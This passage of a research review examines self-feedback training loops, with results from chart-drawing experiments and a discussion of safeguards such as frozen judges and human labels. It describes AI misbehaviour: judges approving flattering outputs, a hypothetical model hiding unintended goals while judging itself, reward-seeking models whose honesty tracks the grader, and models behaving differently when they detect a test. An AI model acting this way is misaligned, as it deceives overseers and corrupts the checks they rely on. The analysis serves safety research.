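Published loops for generated images are too short to show whether they would collapse. SILMM ran for three rounds, and SRUM and UniCorn scored their pictures once. Huang and colleagues stopped after 380 steps. The majority-vote loop on DAPO still showed no sign of collapse after about as many steps, although steps in such different experiments are not directly comparable.

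The labels that models generate for questions about images can be unreliable, and in one study they became less accurate over the rounds. *First SFT, Second RL, Third UPT* (2025) uses the same majority-vote reward for such questions. In *VisPlay* (2025), a model writes increasingly difficult questions about images and learns from its own answers. The estimated accuracy of its labels fell from 72% to 61% over the rounds, but its accuracy on the first round's questions still rose from 44% to 49%. In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), people checked 500 self-generated questions and found that 24% of the majority-vote labels and 18% of the labels from a model acting as judge were wrong.

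One image-drawing loop did improve through four rounds, but it did not rely on the model's judgment to check its training pictures. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL to draw charts. In each round, BAGEL drew charts, read them to find its mistakes, and wrote plotting programs for more charts of the kinds it got wrong. Running a program produced a picture and an exact record of its contents. If the record matched the specification, the chart became a training example.

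The score below is the share of requirements that the charts met, according to a frozen copy of BAGEL's original understanding branch:

| Training, after four rounds | Familiar words | Rare words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| More of the original data | 46.3% | 46.1% |
| Verified charts, without targeting mistakes | 56.7% | 50.7% |
| Full loop, with a frozen reader to find mistakes | 60.0% | 55.2% |
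| Full loop | 60.2% | 56.2% |

A judge from another model family found the same trend. Most of the gain came from the verified charts, and BAGEL's diagnosis of its own mistakes added a few points. When BAGEL trained for one round on the better of two of its own drawings, it gained only 0.5 points on familiar words, compared with 8.6 for verified charts. This was a weak form of self-feedback, since other loops choose from eight or more pictures, but it shows that a judge can do little when neither picture is right.

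Wang, Shi and colleagues also updated the drawing and reading weights separately, which avoids the loss of understanding seen when UniCorn trained BAGEL only to draw. The reader correctly detected 87.4% of the properties in altered charts, up from 55.6%.

People did less during this loop, but they had chosen the seven chart types, written the checks and set the rules for selecting new examples. And no program can check whether a photograph-like picture shows two cats on a red sofa. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (2026) similarly attributes successful self-improvement on text to the pipelines that people design around the model. It found that OLMo-2 models of every size tested failed to improve when they trained repeatedly on their own text in a simple loop.

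### Faults that the generator and judge share

These failures make a broader argument against self-feedback more plausible. A model with a fault may both produce faulty outputs and approve them, so that each round strengthens the fault. Suppose 10% of a model's answers flatter the user, and its judge accepts 60% of flattering answers and 40% of the others. Each round multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5. If those rates stay the same and the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly, 46% of its answers will be flattering after five rounds and 87% after ten. The growth in answer length in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* may have had a similar cause.

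In the most serious version of the argument, a model has acquired goals its developers did not intend and understands how its training works. As judge, it could approve outputs that protect those goals, and it would have more chances to hide the goals than if people judged the outputs. None of the studies described here tested for this.

A proponent of the argument has conceded that feedback from models did more good than harm in early experiments with language models, such as Constitutional AI. But a fault that grows by a few points per round is easy to miss in a short experiment, especially if the final evaluation does not measure it.

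### Learning what the grader wants

Long training can also teach a model to pay attention to its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The model did not grade itself, so this was not self-feedback.

The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented news articles, textbooks and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, while OpenAI's leadership preferred ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then measured

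$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $f$ is the use of list comprehensions, $G$ is what the grader prefers and $D$ what the developer prefers. If the first copy uses them 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour.

The gap tended to grow from early to late versions, including when the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users. The gaps stayed small in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

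To check the measure, the researchers applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. This version had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Self-feedback might make this problem worse, because a model may predict its own verdicts more easily than another grader's. It might make no difference. Repeating the experiment on successive versions of a self-judging model would help settle the question.

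### What safeguards can detect

Developers can limit how far a model drifts, freeze the judge, add an outside check or have people label new outputs. These safeguards respond to different failures:

| Safeguard | What it can detect or prevent | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staying close to a reference model | Large changes in the model's outputs | Faults already in the reference model, and small changes that ruin an answer |
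| A frozen judge | Nothing by itself, but it stops the judge from changing with the generator | The judge's original errors |
| An outside check | Errors in whatever it measures | Everything else, and any errors it shares with the model |
| Human labels on new outputs | Growing disagreement between the judge and people | Rare faults, and faults that people overlook |

Distance from the reference model does not reliably show when a model is collapsing. It jumped when the model of Shafayat and colleagues collapsed, but in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a majority-vote loop fell to near-zero accuracy while the distance stayed low. A final answer takes up only a few tokens, so a model can change it without moving far from the reference model. In experiments by Wang, He and colleagues, limiting the distance gave Llama-3 an accuracy of 81.8% after two rounds, compared with 80.7% without the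 limit, but CREAM reached 83.4%.

More evidence supports freezing the judge. It prevented most of the further damage when Zhu and colleagues corrupted a model's rewards, and fixed votes stabilised training on DAPO. In the chart experiment, freezing the judge lowered performance by at most a point after four rounds. But if a frozen judge always favours flattering answers, the generator can still learn to flatter.

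An outside check can catch such a fault only if it measures flattery. The plotting programs, for instance, could verify a chart's numbers and labels, but not whether the chart presented the data sensibly. A second model can assess more qualities, though it may have learned the same mistakes.

People can notice a problem that nobody designed a check for, provided they look at the model's current outputs. Labels on the first round's outputs are weak evidence about the tenth round's. Even a modest sample is useful. If people compare 200 new pairs and agree with the judge on 75% of them, the margin of error is about six percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a later fall to 60% but not one to 72%. But if one output in 500 has a dangerous fault, a sample of 200 outputs will contain no example about two thirds of the time. The sample should also come from ordinary use, because a model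 that has learned to score well with its grader may behave differently when it detects a test.
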